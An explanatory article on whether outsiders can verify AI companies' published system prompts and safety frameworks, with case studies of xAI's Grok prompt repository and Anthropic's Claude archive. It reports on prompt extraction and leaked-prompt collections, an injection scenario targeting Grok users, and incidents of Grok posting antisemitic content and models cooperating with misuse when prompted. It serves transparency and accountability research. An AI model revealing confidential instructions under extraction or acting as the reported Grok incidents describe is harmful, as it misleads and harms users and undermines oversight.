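# Can outsiders verify AI companies' promises to publish system prompts and safety processes?

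## What is promised, and what it would take to check it

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a user's messages to steer the answers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It typically covers the assistant's name and tone, the requests it should decline and the tools it may use. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, though Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok, publish some of theirs. Published safety documents are more common. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards.

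All of these are statements by a company about itself. To check whether they are complete, current and true, a reader needs something to compare them with. The obvious candidates are the text that actually reaches the model and the records of the decision to release it, but both are kept inside the company.

### How a chatbot's input comes together

A language model takes one text as input and predicts what comes next. Before every answer, software on the company's servers therefore has to join everything the model needs into that text, and the user's question may be a very small part of it. OpenAI documents this procedure for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. The text follows a format that mimics one of OpenAI's commercial interfaces.

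The text begins with a system message that gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff date, today's date and the amount of reasoning it should do. Next is a developer message, which contains the instructions that most people mean by "system prompt", followed by descriptions of the functions the model can call and the format each request must take. The user's question comes next. In OpenAI's worked example, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a request to a weather function, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result (sunny, a temperature of 20) to the end of the text as a new message. The software then submits the whole text again, and the model writes its reply. Web search results would be added in the same way.

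Anthropic orders the parts differently. Its *Define tools* page, for programmers who reach Claude through the company's API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another), shows a template in which the programmer's own system prompt is only one part of what the model reads. The template opens with a sentence about tools, followed by formatting rules, tool definitions, the programmer's system prompt and some tool settings.

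System prompts also contain blanks that software fills in for each conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a placeholder for the current date and time near the end of the prompt that Anthropic published for its Claude Fable 5.1 model. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-hosting site GitHub, likewise publishes its Grok prompts there largely as templates. The deployed prompt is the full text the model receives in the live product, with the blanks filled in and the tool descriptions attached. It will therefore often differ from the published prompt, which is the text a company says is its system prompt, and some of that difference is innocent and unavoidable.

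The user sees none of this. In an ordinary chat product, the browser sends the message and receives the answer, and the message is joined to the system prompt in between. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, points out that some developers add an instruction to decline requests for the prompt. Programmers are only a little better off. In August 2025 Willison sent OpenAI's GPT-5 model the words "current date" through the API, with no system prompt of his own, and got the correct date back. When he added an instruction to speak French, he got the correct date in French. A model cannot learn today's date from its training, so OpenAI must have been adding text that he had not written and could not see. People who run gpt-oss on their own machines assemble the input themselves and can read all of it, but few users do this.

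### What a safety framework and a system card contain

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring elements. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. The others are measures against theft of the model, safeguards on its use, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, rules on how thoroughly and how often to test, and arrangements for accountability and for revising the policy. Not every framework has all nine. All twelve describe some form of accountability, while eight set conditions for halting development.

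The main promise in such a document is conditional. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. To check this promise, an outsider would need evidence of what the tests showed and what the company then did. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the safeguards are sufficient.

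In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests, how often it refused benign ones, and how it performed in longer conversations and on questions about elections. The safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model used through the API without a system prompt. Test results therefore apply to the model with a particular prompt, and may change if the company later changes that prompt.

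The promises in these documents vary widely in how easily anyone could catch a company breaking them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' texts and gave firm commitments ("we will") more credit than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The paper quotes both kinds. OpenAI promised to "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" for major deployments, including the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying. Anyone can check on launch day whether each item has been published, though OpenAI decides which deployments count as major. xAI, by contrast, wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Nothing xAI published or omitted could contradict that statement, because it describes a state of mind that a company could sincerely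 hold while releasing almost anything.

### Four questions to put to a publication

Outsiders can establish whether a company has published its system prompts by searching its website for each product. Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude chat apps but not for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work, an omission Willison regrets. The same search works for safety processes. Stelling and colleagues named six companies that had promised a safety framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and had not published one.

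**Is it complete?** Anthropic states on *System prompts*, the index page to its archive, that for current models it publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. The archive also omits the tool descriptions. For *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Claude to list its tools and received 23 names. Disclosure of a safety process is complete if the framework describes every step that matters and the system card reports every relevant test, including the ones that went badly. Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks unclear on who has the final decision or a veto, which is a large omission.

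**Is the published text the one in use?** A company can change the live prompt without updating the public copy. In July 2025 Willison urged xAI to make its repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because xAI was then copying the texts over by hand. Safety frameworks also go out of date. The third version of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, so anyone still using the second version was relying on a promise no longer in force. The relevant text for any model is the one that applied when the company decided to release it. Without dated versions and a log of changes, an outsider may be unable to tell which text that was.

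**Does the company act on it?** For a prompt, this means checking whether the product behaves as the instructions describe. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample exchange in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the assistant declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison typed in the same request and got the sample reply nearly word for word. This is decent evidence that the prompt reaches the model and has its intended effect, although training on the same example could have a similar result. For a safety process, it means checking whether staff ran the tests, reported them honestly and held a model back when the policy required it. Behaviour visible from outside is little help with this. A company with sound practices and sparse documents can look worse than one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and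 Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

### Who is looking, and what they can reach

Users can read what a company publishes, watch how the product behaves and ask the model for its instructions. Getting a model to output its deployed prompt is called prompt extraction, and sometimes asking is enough. But a user sees only one account in one configuration, and the text the model outputs may not match its actual prompt.

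Researchers with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Their advantage over ordinary users is that they can ask the same question thousands of times and compare the answers statistically. They usually work through the API, but Anthropic notes that updates to its published prompts do not apply to the API, so researchers may learn little from experiments there about the prompt deployed in the chat app.

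External evaluators, organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, sometimes get inside access, meaning logs, internal documents, interviews with staff or unreleased models. They can check whether the company acts on its framework, but usually by agreement with the company, which then has a say in what they look at. In the 2025 version of its policy, for instance, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year but confined it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff wrote the required risk report without assessing whether its conclusion was right. An audit requires more than this, because it is an independent check against a stated standard, based on inside access.

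Regulators can demand information without a company's invitation. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply theirs to the EU AI Office. By contrast, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 gave the public no way to verify what companies had done, apart from one commitment on public reporting, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). However, Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of the Californian law.

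The public can also learn from whistleblowers, who may have seen the records that everyone else lacks, but their disclosures are irregular and readers often can't confirm them. The reporting channels in companies' frameworks are mostly internal. Anthropic, for example, promised its staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report concerns to the officer responsible for its policy, with complaints about that officer going to the board. More importantly for outsiders, it also promised not to impose contract terms that would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

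### Why one contradiction outweighs many matches

A published prompt is complete only if the model receives no other instructions, so one genuine instruction missing from the published text refutes a claim of completeness. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, xAI publicly attributed the failure partly to an instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for the line in the history of xAI's public repository and did not find it. Because xAI itself had disclosed the line, its authenticity was not in doubt, and its absence showed that the repository had been incomplete.

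Matches accumulate much more slowly. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a prompt is complete or that it conceals an extra instruction, and suppose the extra instruction would show itself in a fraction $q$ of test questions. If $n$ independent questions turn up nothing, the probability that the prompt is complete rises to

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-q)^n}.$$

If $q$ is 1 in 100, 300 clean answers raise the observer's confidence to about 95%, but if $q$ is 1 in 1,000, they raise it only to about 57%. An instruction that applies only to one topic or a small group of users could have a $q$ of practically zero for anyone who does not know where to look.

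Most evidence used to refute a company's claims is weaker than an admission by the company. When another user extracted what appeared to be GPT-5's hidden API prompt, Willison could not reproduce the result, but he thought it was probably accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of leaked prompts, compared copies of the same prompt from independent collections and found high overlap, but could not establish that these were the versions in use. Agreement among copies makes it less likely that the model invented the text, but it is weaker evidence that the prompt is current, since every copy may be equally old.

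In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with texts that others had leaked or reconstructed for the same models. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word sequences recurred verbatim in the leaked text; in the fifth, 38% did. The leaked texts were also far longer, averaging 20,215 words against 3,080. The overlap makes it more probable that the published text is, or was, in use. If the roughly 17,000 extra words are genuine, the published text is not the whole prompt, but Patsakis and colleagues say plainly that they cannot verify the leaked files. Even genuine extra words would not show that Anthropic made a false claim, because Anthropic claims on its current index page to publish only one version of a core prompt.

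Safety documents follow the same pattern. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. That one launch was enough for Stelling and colleagues to show that xAI had not followed through. If another company published ten system cards on time, outsiders would know that it publishes on time, but not whether each card reported every test.

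## xAI's public repository of Grok's system prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, the day after an unapproved change to one of them had the chatbot lecturing strangers about "white genocide" in South Africa. The texts are in a repository called grok-prompts on GitHub, which keeps every earlier version of a file and records each change, known as a commit, with its date and the exact lines added or removed. Anyone can therefore see what the public copy contained on a given day. Finding out whether Grok was running on the same text is harder, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from occasions when something went wrong.

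### Two unapproved changes

In February 2025, before the repository existed, users of the social network X noticed a strange line in Grok's system prompt. It told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk runs xAI. As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Musk, he said, had no part in it. (The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a sheet from a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, puts the incident in February 2024. This is a slip, because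 the sheet itself links to Nolan's article of 24 February 2025.)

Users could find the line because xAI did not try to stop Grok from revealing its instructions. Babuschkin defended this policy in a since-deleted post, preserved in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*: "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do." He also said the system was working as it should. He was partly right, since outsiders found a bad instruction and got it removed. But they found it only after it had gone live, and they could be sure it was real only because xAI admitted to it.

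Removing the line may not have undone its effect. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder reported tests from April in which Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. The tests can't establish that, because a chatbot's answers also vary with the wording of a question and the results of a web search. When someone called on xAI to be open about these other controls too, Babuschkin answered "Good point", but the promise xAI made in May covered only prompts.

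The May incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. People who asked it about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's results got long replies about the killing of white farmers. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the behaviour that day, and two news outlets confirmed it independently. xAI issued a statement the next day, which VentureBeat printed, saying that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

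xAI made three promises in response. It would publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can check only the first of these, since both the review process and the monitoring team are inside the company. The wording of the first promise was broad. The public was to have the chance to read and comment on "every prompt change" that xAI made.

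At that point, xAI did not publish the change that had caused the trouble. VentureBeat noted that the company had given no details of exactly what had changed or how the change had passed the approval process. The closest thing to a copy was a text that Grok produced when asked, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci circulated. It reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. If the text was genuine, it might explain why, on 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, but The Decoder could not get confirmation from xAI that the two were connected.

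### The missing lines of July 2025

Grok failed again on 8 July 2025, less than two months after the repository was created. Its account on X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could consult a published prompt. Willison read it, and his best guess on 10 July was that two instructions had caused the behavior. The first was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and the second was not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that had good evidence behind them. The second instruction was public, so outsiders could read it during the incident and later see in the repository's history that xAI had removed it.

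On 12 July xAI gave its own explanation and blamed different text. It said that an update to a code path upstream of the Grok account was active for 16 hours and had exposed the bot to extremist posts. Staff then removed or altered parts of the instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies, and identified three lines, which Willison quoted. The first, already described, was that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to go along with hate speech earlier in the same thread when it should have refused.

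The two sets of instructions are easy to confuse because one mentions claims that are "politically incorrect" and the other mentions people who are "politically correct". Only the first was in the public prompt. If xAI's diagnosis is right, Willison read the published text carefully but blamed the wrong instructions, because the ones responsible weren't published. Partial publication can mislead readers in a way that secrecy does not, because they will naturally look for the cause in the part they have instead of recognizing that it could be anywhere.

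xAI's diagnosis is itself hard to check. To repeat the ablations, an outsider would need the complete instructions as they stood on 8 July, the surrounding software and the same version of the model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to put the blame on a prompt at all, because a small change of prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. On his view the fault lay at least partly in how xAI had trained the model, and a perfect repository would have shown only what set it off. xAI also had some reason to prefer its own explanation, as a prompt is much cheaper to fix than a model. None of this affects the finding about completeness, since xAI had stated that Grok was receiving the three lines, whether or not they caused the posts.

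The omission may not have been deliberate. If software upstream of the bot added the lines, xAI's staff could have accurately copied the main prompt file to GitHub and still missed them. In that case, the published file would have been only part of the deployed prompt, and readers on GitHub could not have known that.

A few days later, the repository worked as xAI had said it would. On 15 July, the company announced that it had found two problems with its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it reasoned that as an AI it had none, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts and pointed readers to GitHub, where Willison (2025) found the commits. One added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk,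 xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, in a separate file, added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity, to which xAI later added the words "even when asked".

Readers thus had the exact wording of each change, its date and the reason for it, and could have objected to any part. They could also ask Grok the same questions and see whether its answers had improved, which would be modest evidence that the new lines had reached the live product. However, someone who had read the entire old prompt would probably not have predicted that Grok would look up Musk's opinions. xAI said it had given no such instruction and that Grok did this because it identified xAI as its maker.

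### Manual copying and blank spaces

After the July incident Willison called xAI's manual updating "clearly not adequate for the job". A change that lasts 16 hours can be reversed before anyone remembers to copy it. Unauthorised changes are a worse problem, because an employee who evades the company's internal review is very unlikely to post the new text on GitHub. A hand-copied repository is therefore least reliable in the situation that led xAI to create it. Automatic copying, which Willison recommended, would catch an unauthorised edit to the prompt file but miss any instructions that another program adds afterwards.

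xAI also writes the files as templates in a language called Jinja, so some passages appear only under certain settings. *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* (大林AI, 2025) includes a Chinese translation of the Grok 3 template. In that template, the line saying Grok can search the web and posts on X appears only if the setting disable_search is off, and the passage on remembering earlier conversations appears only if enable_memory is on. A reader can't tell which settings apply to a particular chat, but can read the wording of every alternative.

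The variables in the same template are less transparent. The public file includes the names of slots such as dynamic_prompt, custom_personality and custom_instructions, but not the text that fills them. Judging by their names, the last two appear to hold preferences set by the user. Readers can't tell from the name dynamic_prompt who writes that slot's contents or what they cover. xAI could put an instruction like the one of February 2025 there without changing the published file, so an unchanged template does not establish that the deployed prompt has stayed the same. There is no evidence that xAI has done this, and software needs such slots for ordinary information such as the current time.

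Variables also make the deployed prompt different for each user. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in December 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Rehberger pointed out that an attacker who slipped text into Grok's input could use these details to target particular people, for example by having Grok tell everyone in the United States that a German city was Seattle. xAI could do this more easily because it writes the prompt. Someone who checks Grok from a single account would not see an instruction meant for other users.

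As far as outsiders can tell, the repository also omitted some prompts entirely. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed its contents: prompts for Grok 4 on X and on Grok's own website, for Grok 3, for the Grok account on X and for a feature that explains posts, plus the text that xAI adds before the prompts of programmers who use Grok's API. The list includes no prompts for Grok's personas. Yet 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* that Grok's website was exposing detailed prompts for them, including a romantic anime character called Ani, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist meant to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

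xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, states, "We publish system prompts for our consumer products". A romantic companion in a chat app is plainly a consumer product. Unless the institute's list left something out, xAI published prompts for some of its consumer products but not others, though it could reply that it never wrote "all". xAI also published the text it adds to programmers' prompts in the API, though the card contained no promise about the API. This is the kind of hidden addition that Willison detected in GPT-5. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes that model's addition as a fixed prefix that reminds the model of the company's safety policy.

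### The prompt as a safety measure

xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported. The card it later published shows that the text of the system prompt matters for more than political bias, because xAI relied on it to make the model safe. Its main safeguard against lying, manipulation and political bias was an instruction in the prompt to avoid them. xAI also found that Grok refused far more harmful requests when the prompt contained its refusal policy, and that a warning about jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions) stopped many of them. With its safeguards in place, the web version of Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful queries in xAI's test, and about 1% when they came with a jailbreak. The test set was in six languages, but xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it had mistakenly run only the English queries for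 its earlier cards.

To judge whether those results still hold, a reader would need both the prompt used in the tests and the one in use today. The August 2025 card at least linked to a place where xAI said it published its prompts. In the Grok 4.1 card, dated 17 November, xAI stated that it had tested the model with "our production system prompt", but the transparency section no longer included the link and covered only data and training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has no transparency section and does not mention published prompts. These omissions alone are weak evidence that xAI has stopped publishing its prompts, because a company can keep a promise without repeating it in every document.

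By then xAI was relying more on training. It had mostly used written instructions to make Grok 4 honest and keep it from flattering users, but it trained Grok 4.1 to behave this way. Still, a test in the Grok 4.20 card suggests that the system prompt had not become less important. xAI measured how often its models cooperated with misuse when the system prompt encouraged them to. Grok 4 did so in 16% of cases, Grok 4.1 in 20% and Grok 4.20 in 32%. The company attributes the increase to the newer model being better at following system prompts. Nothing suggests that xAI's own prompt encourages misuse. But if Grok 4.20 follows its system prompt more closely than earlier models did, an unpublished instruction would probably have more effect on it.

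### Ten months without an update

On 23 September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the name xAI now uses there, showed that grok-prompts had last been updated on 18 November 2025. That was the day after the date on the Grok 4.1 card, so the final update may have been for that model. xAI had maintained the repository for six months, then left it unchanged for ten. SourcePulse, an independent tracking site, rated the repository inactive on its *grok-prompts* page as of the end of May 2026 and put the last commit six months earlier. The company was still using GitHub and updated three of its other repositories on 10 September 2026. The description of grok-prompts still reads "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X", as if the contents were current.

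The easiest check in this case is to look at the date of the repository's last update, which requires neither statistics nor tricking Grok into revealing its instructions. There is one possible innocent explanation for the lack of newer updates: xAI may have stopped updating the public prompts because the live ones stopped changing.

That is very hard to believe, because xAI has released Grok 4.20 since the last update, and SpaceXAI has issued model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The first line of the published Grok 3 template identifies the model as Grok 3, so a prompt on the same pattern would need at least a new first line for each new model. Grok 4.20 can also run as several agents working together, and xAI mentions in passing that each agent has its own instructions. xAI left the multi-agent version out of an honesty test because the test's system prompts interfered with those instructions.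 The Future of Life Institute's list of the repository's contents in November 2025 includes no instructions for separate agents.

Leaked prompts provide weaker evidence. By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts that outsiders have extracted from chatbots, included texts for Grok 4.2 with several personality variations. Nobody outside xAI can confirm that these texts are genuine, but the argument doesn't depend on them. xAI's promise of May 2025 covered "every prompt change" and had no end date, so a single change to Grok's prompt since 18 November, however small, would break it.

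xAI does not appear to have explained why the updates stopped, or to have moved the chat prompts somewhere else. In July 2026 it did publish the prompts for Grok Build, its programming tool, along with the tool's source code in a separate repository. Those are instructions for a different product. Users have not lost interest in the old repository either. The GitHub listing shows what appear to be 66 open comments and 27 proposed edits, which is the kind of feedback that xAI had invited.

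### Two verdicts on the same repository

Observers came to opposite conclusions about xAI's record within a few months. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited the company with publishing regularly and wrote that the repository contained "the full text of the system prompt" used across its Grok products. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products.

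Some of the disagreement comes from timing. When the institute compiled its sheet, the latest commit was recent and "regularly" was a fair description. "Full text" was too generous even then, because in July 2025 xAI had quoted instructions that it had never published. The sheet covers the incidents of February and May that year but omits the one in July. An assessor who compared xAI's explanation with the repository's history, as Willison had done four months earlier, would have had to qualify the claim.

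Willison's sentence is too strict if taken literally, since xAI's repository was still online and he had written about it himself. He does not say why he left it out. He was most likely counting only companies whose published prompts users could still expect to match the product, and by April 2026 the newest file in grok-prompts was five months old. That standard is more useful to someone who wants to know Grok's current system prompt.

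The repository still has some value as a historical source. It documents instructions that xAI was willing to show for Grok between May and November 2025, including the "politically incorrect" line and the corrections that followed the searches for Musk's opinions. But after July 2025, nobody can treat a line's absence from the repository as proof that Grok never received it.

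## Anthropic's published Claude prompts and the prompts users have extracted

Anthropic has published Claude's system prompts for more than two years and still updates them, whereas xAI no longer updates its Grok repository. Alex Albert, who led Anthropic's developer relations, announced the archive on X in August 2024. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, the archive would show the prompts then in use on the Claude website and in the iOS and Android apps, but not in the API. An early edition covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, and Anthropic printed the changes between versions in bold.

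The archive now has a page for each model, but Anthropic claims less for it than it once did. Anthropic seems to have added the warning described earlier, that it publishes only one version of the core prompt, after April 2026. The archive was still a single page that month, and what looks like an earlier wording of Anthropic's page refers to separate pages for each model but lacks the warning. The practice is probably older than the warning, because a copy of Claude's prompt that leaked in May 2025 had long search instructions that the archive lacked.

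### Comparing dated versions

Since Anthropic keeps the old prompts online with their dates, outsiders can see what it changed from one model to the next. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) used the programming tool Claude Code to split the archive into a file for each model and give each version an artificial commit date matching its publication date. Ordinary programming software could then display every added and deleted line.

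Two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Willison used this history to compare its prompt with that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had greatly expanded the child safety section and now told Claude to treat the rest of a conversation with extreme caution after refusing a request for child safety reasons. It had also added rules against giving precise diet or exercise targets to people who show signs of disordered eating and against pressing users to stay when they were ready to leave. Anthropic had deleted a statement that Donald Trump was president, and Willison attributed this to the new model's later knowledge cutoff.

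Outsiders can be certain of the wording of such changes, but they mostly have to guess at the reasons. Opus 4.7's prompt dropped an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed this was because the new model no longer overused them. By 24 July the instruction was back in the prompt for Opus 5, and in September it appeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) interpreted it as a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic had failed to train out of the model.

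More importantly, Fable 5.1's prompt dropped two rules from the Fable 5 prompt, which had told Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it and not to thank them merely for reaching out. Breunig suggested a charitable explanation, that the rules made Claude end conversations abruptly, and an uncharitable one, that they reduced use of the product. The archive doesn't show which is right, but without it few people would have known that the rules were removed.

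The dates on published prompts also may not show when an instruction took effect. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of that model's page, has three versions of the English prompt, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The November version, dated six days after the US midterm elections, added a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. For example, Claude may name candidates who fit a person's views but shouldn't fill out a ballot for that person. If the instruction took effect on the date shown, Claude had answered voters' questions without it, but Claude may have had it all along if Anthropic only published it that day. The same update added a new model, Fable 5.2, to the list of Anthropic's products, so the timing may have had nothing to do with the election.

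Anthropic also controls the old entries and could alter them. Outside copies offer some protection, and Willison now has a script that checks for new versions every day. In November 2025, Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had added a line about rude users to the Haiku 4.5 prompt on the 19th of that month. His September 2026 description of the Haiku 4.5 page mentioned only versions from October 2025 and January 2026. He may have skipped one, but if the November entry is gone, an outside copy would be the best evidence that it existed.

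### What the archive leaves out

The API was the first omission from the archive, and it is still left out. Programmers who use the API normally write their own system prompts, so the archive's text has no obvious place there. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4 told the model its exact name. In a May 2025 test described in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked the model through the API what it was, and it replied only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. This suggests that the chat prompt was absent, though the API could have added some other text.

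Willison found the second omission, the tool descriptions, by reading a leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt. A well-known prompt extractor who goes by Pliny had posted it a few days earlier. The copy began with the text that Anthropic had published, followed by a great deal of unpublished material. The instructions for web search alone came to 6,471 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They required Claude to use at least five tool calls when a user asked for a "deep dive", and to quote at most one passage of fewer than 15 words from its sources in any answer.

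These instructions shape what users get, and leaving them out can make the archive misleading as a history. In September 2026 Willison found a long new section in the published Fable 5.1 prompt that forbade Claude to reproduce song lyrics. News had just broken that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubted this was a coincidence. He may be right about the timing of that section, but the search instructions in the leaked copy of May 2025 already banned lyrics "in ANY form", with an example in which Claude declines to supply a verse of "Let It Go" for a child's party. If the copy is genuine, someone relying on the published prompts for Fable would date the ban more than a year too late.

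Anthropic still omits tool descriptions from the prompts it publishes. Willison regretted their absence again in April 2026, and the November version of the Opus 5 prompt has none. Breunig compared extracted copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts, so he could see changes in sections that the published Opus 5 prompt lacks. One change was to the rule about how many searches to run, which had given numbers for easy, medium and hard questions and now lets Claude run as many as it needs but no more. Another change concerned sensitive information. Salaries and savings balances counted as sensitive, but rent and loan payments did not and were "storable". Users might well want to know what an assistant may store about their finances, but they can't find out from the published prompt.

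In September Willison found another gap. The published Fable 5 prompt had described a tool that let Claude end an abusive conversation after one warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt didn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked the model about it, the answer included detailed rules for its use. According to that answer, the rules came from blocks of text that follow the core prompt and vary with which features are switched on. The answer is the only source for this, and models often describe themselves wrongly, but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning that it publishes only one version.

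### Why models can repeat their prompts

A language model can quote any part of the text it receives. Users rely on this when they paste in a contract and ask for the termination clause. The system prompt is part of the same text, so the model can quote it just as easily. A developer can instruct the model to keep the prompt confidential or train it to refuse, but this only makes disclosure less likely, and users can phrase their requests in endless ways. A separate filter can block some answers before they reach the screen. Willison's view in May 2025 was that "you can't stop a system prompt from leaking".

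In July 2025 Willison observed in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, his running log on the subject, that OpenAI mostly didn't seem to protect ChatGPT's system prompts. But two weeks later he found it very hard to get GPT-5 to reveal the hidden system prompt in its API.

People who succeed in extracting a system prompt often post it in a public collection. The best known is *System Prompts Leaks*, which had about 70,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) by autumn 2026 and covered products from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Such collections contain only apparent successes, so they can't show how often extraction fails or how often a model produced a convincing but wrong text.

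The texts may also have been edited. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, whose GitHub account hosts the collection, wrote to Breunig that he had tidied many of his files to make them readable and that getting Claude to write out its prompt involved various complications (Breunig, 2025, *Claude's System Prompt*). If a line is missing from one of these files, either Johnson or the model may have left it out.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

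A model can produce a plausible system prompt whether or not it has one, so one way to check an extracted prompt is to ask for it repeatedly and compare the results. In July 2025 OpenAI launched study mode, a version of ChatGPT that acts as a tutor, and said that it ran on custom instructions written with teachers. Willison asked for those instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. Model output is partly random, so an invented text of that length would very probably have varied with the wording of the request. The text also matched OpenAI's description of what the instructions were for. It was very likely the real prompt, as Willison thought.

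However, a model can also repeat a prompt it memorised in training, since many web pages now contain old prompts, both published and leaked. Identical answers are therefore unlikely to be made up, but the model may still be reciting them from memory. The text is better evidence of the current prompt if it includes something too recent for the model to have learned in training, such as today's date or the user's own settings.

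It is hard to tell whether a leaked prompt is genuine by comparing it with the product's behaviour. According to the leaked Claude 4 prompt, artifacts (the small programs the model builds in a chat) could use only a fixed list of code libraries. Willison knew this was untrue because he had used a library that wasn't on the list. The mismatch doesn't prove the leak was fake, since Anthropic's staff could have given the model an incomplete list. A match is also weak evidence if the model would have behaved the same way without the instruction.

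The third check is to compare an extracted text with the part the company has published. The opening of the leaked Claude 4 copy matched. *claude system prompt*, a write-up on GitHub, describes an extraction from 15 January 2026 in which the section corresponding to Anthropic's published text came after sections on past chats, files and installed skills. A passage from *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, a June 2026 thread on the forum Hacker News, is almost identical to Anthropic's published prompt for that model.

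How much such a match proves depends on which text came out first. If a leak appears before the official version and the two agree word for word, the leaker almost certainly had the real prompt, so the sections Anthropic didn't publish are somewhat credible too. If the official version came first, anyone could have copied it and invented the rest. The matching passages in the Fable 5 texts don't show which came first, and the same problem applies to the collections that Patsakis and colleagues compared with Anthropic's archive.

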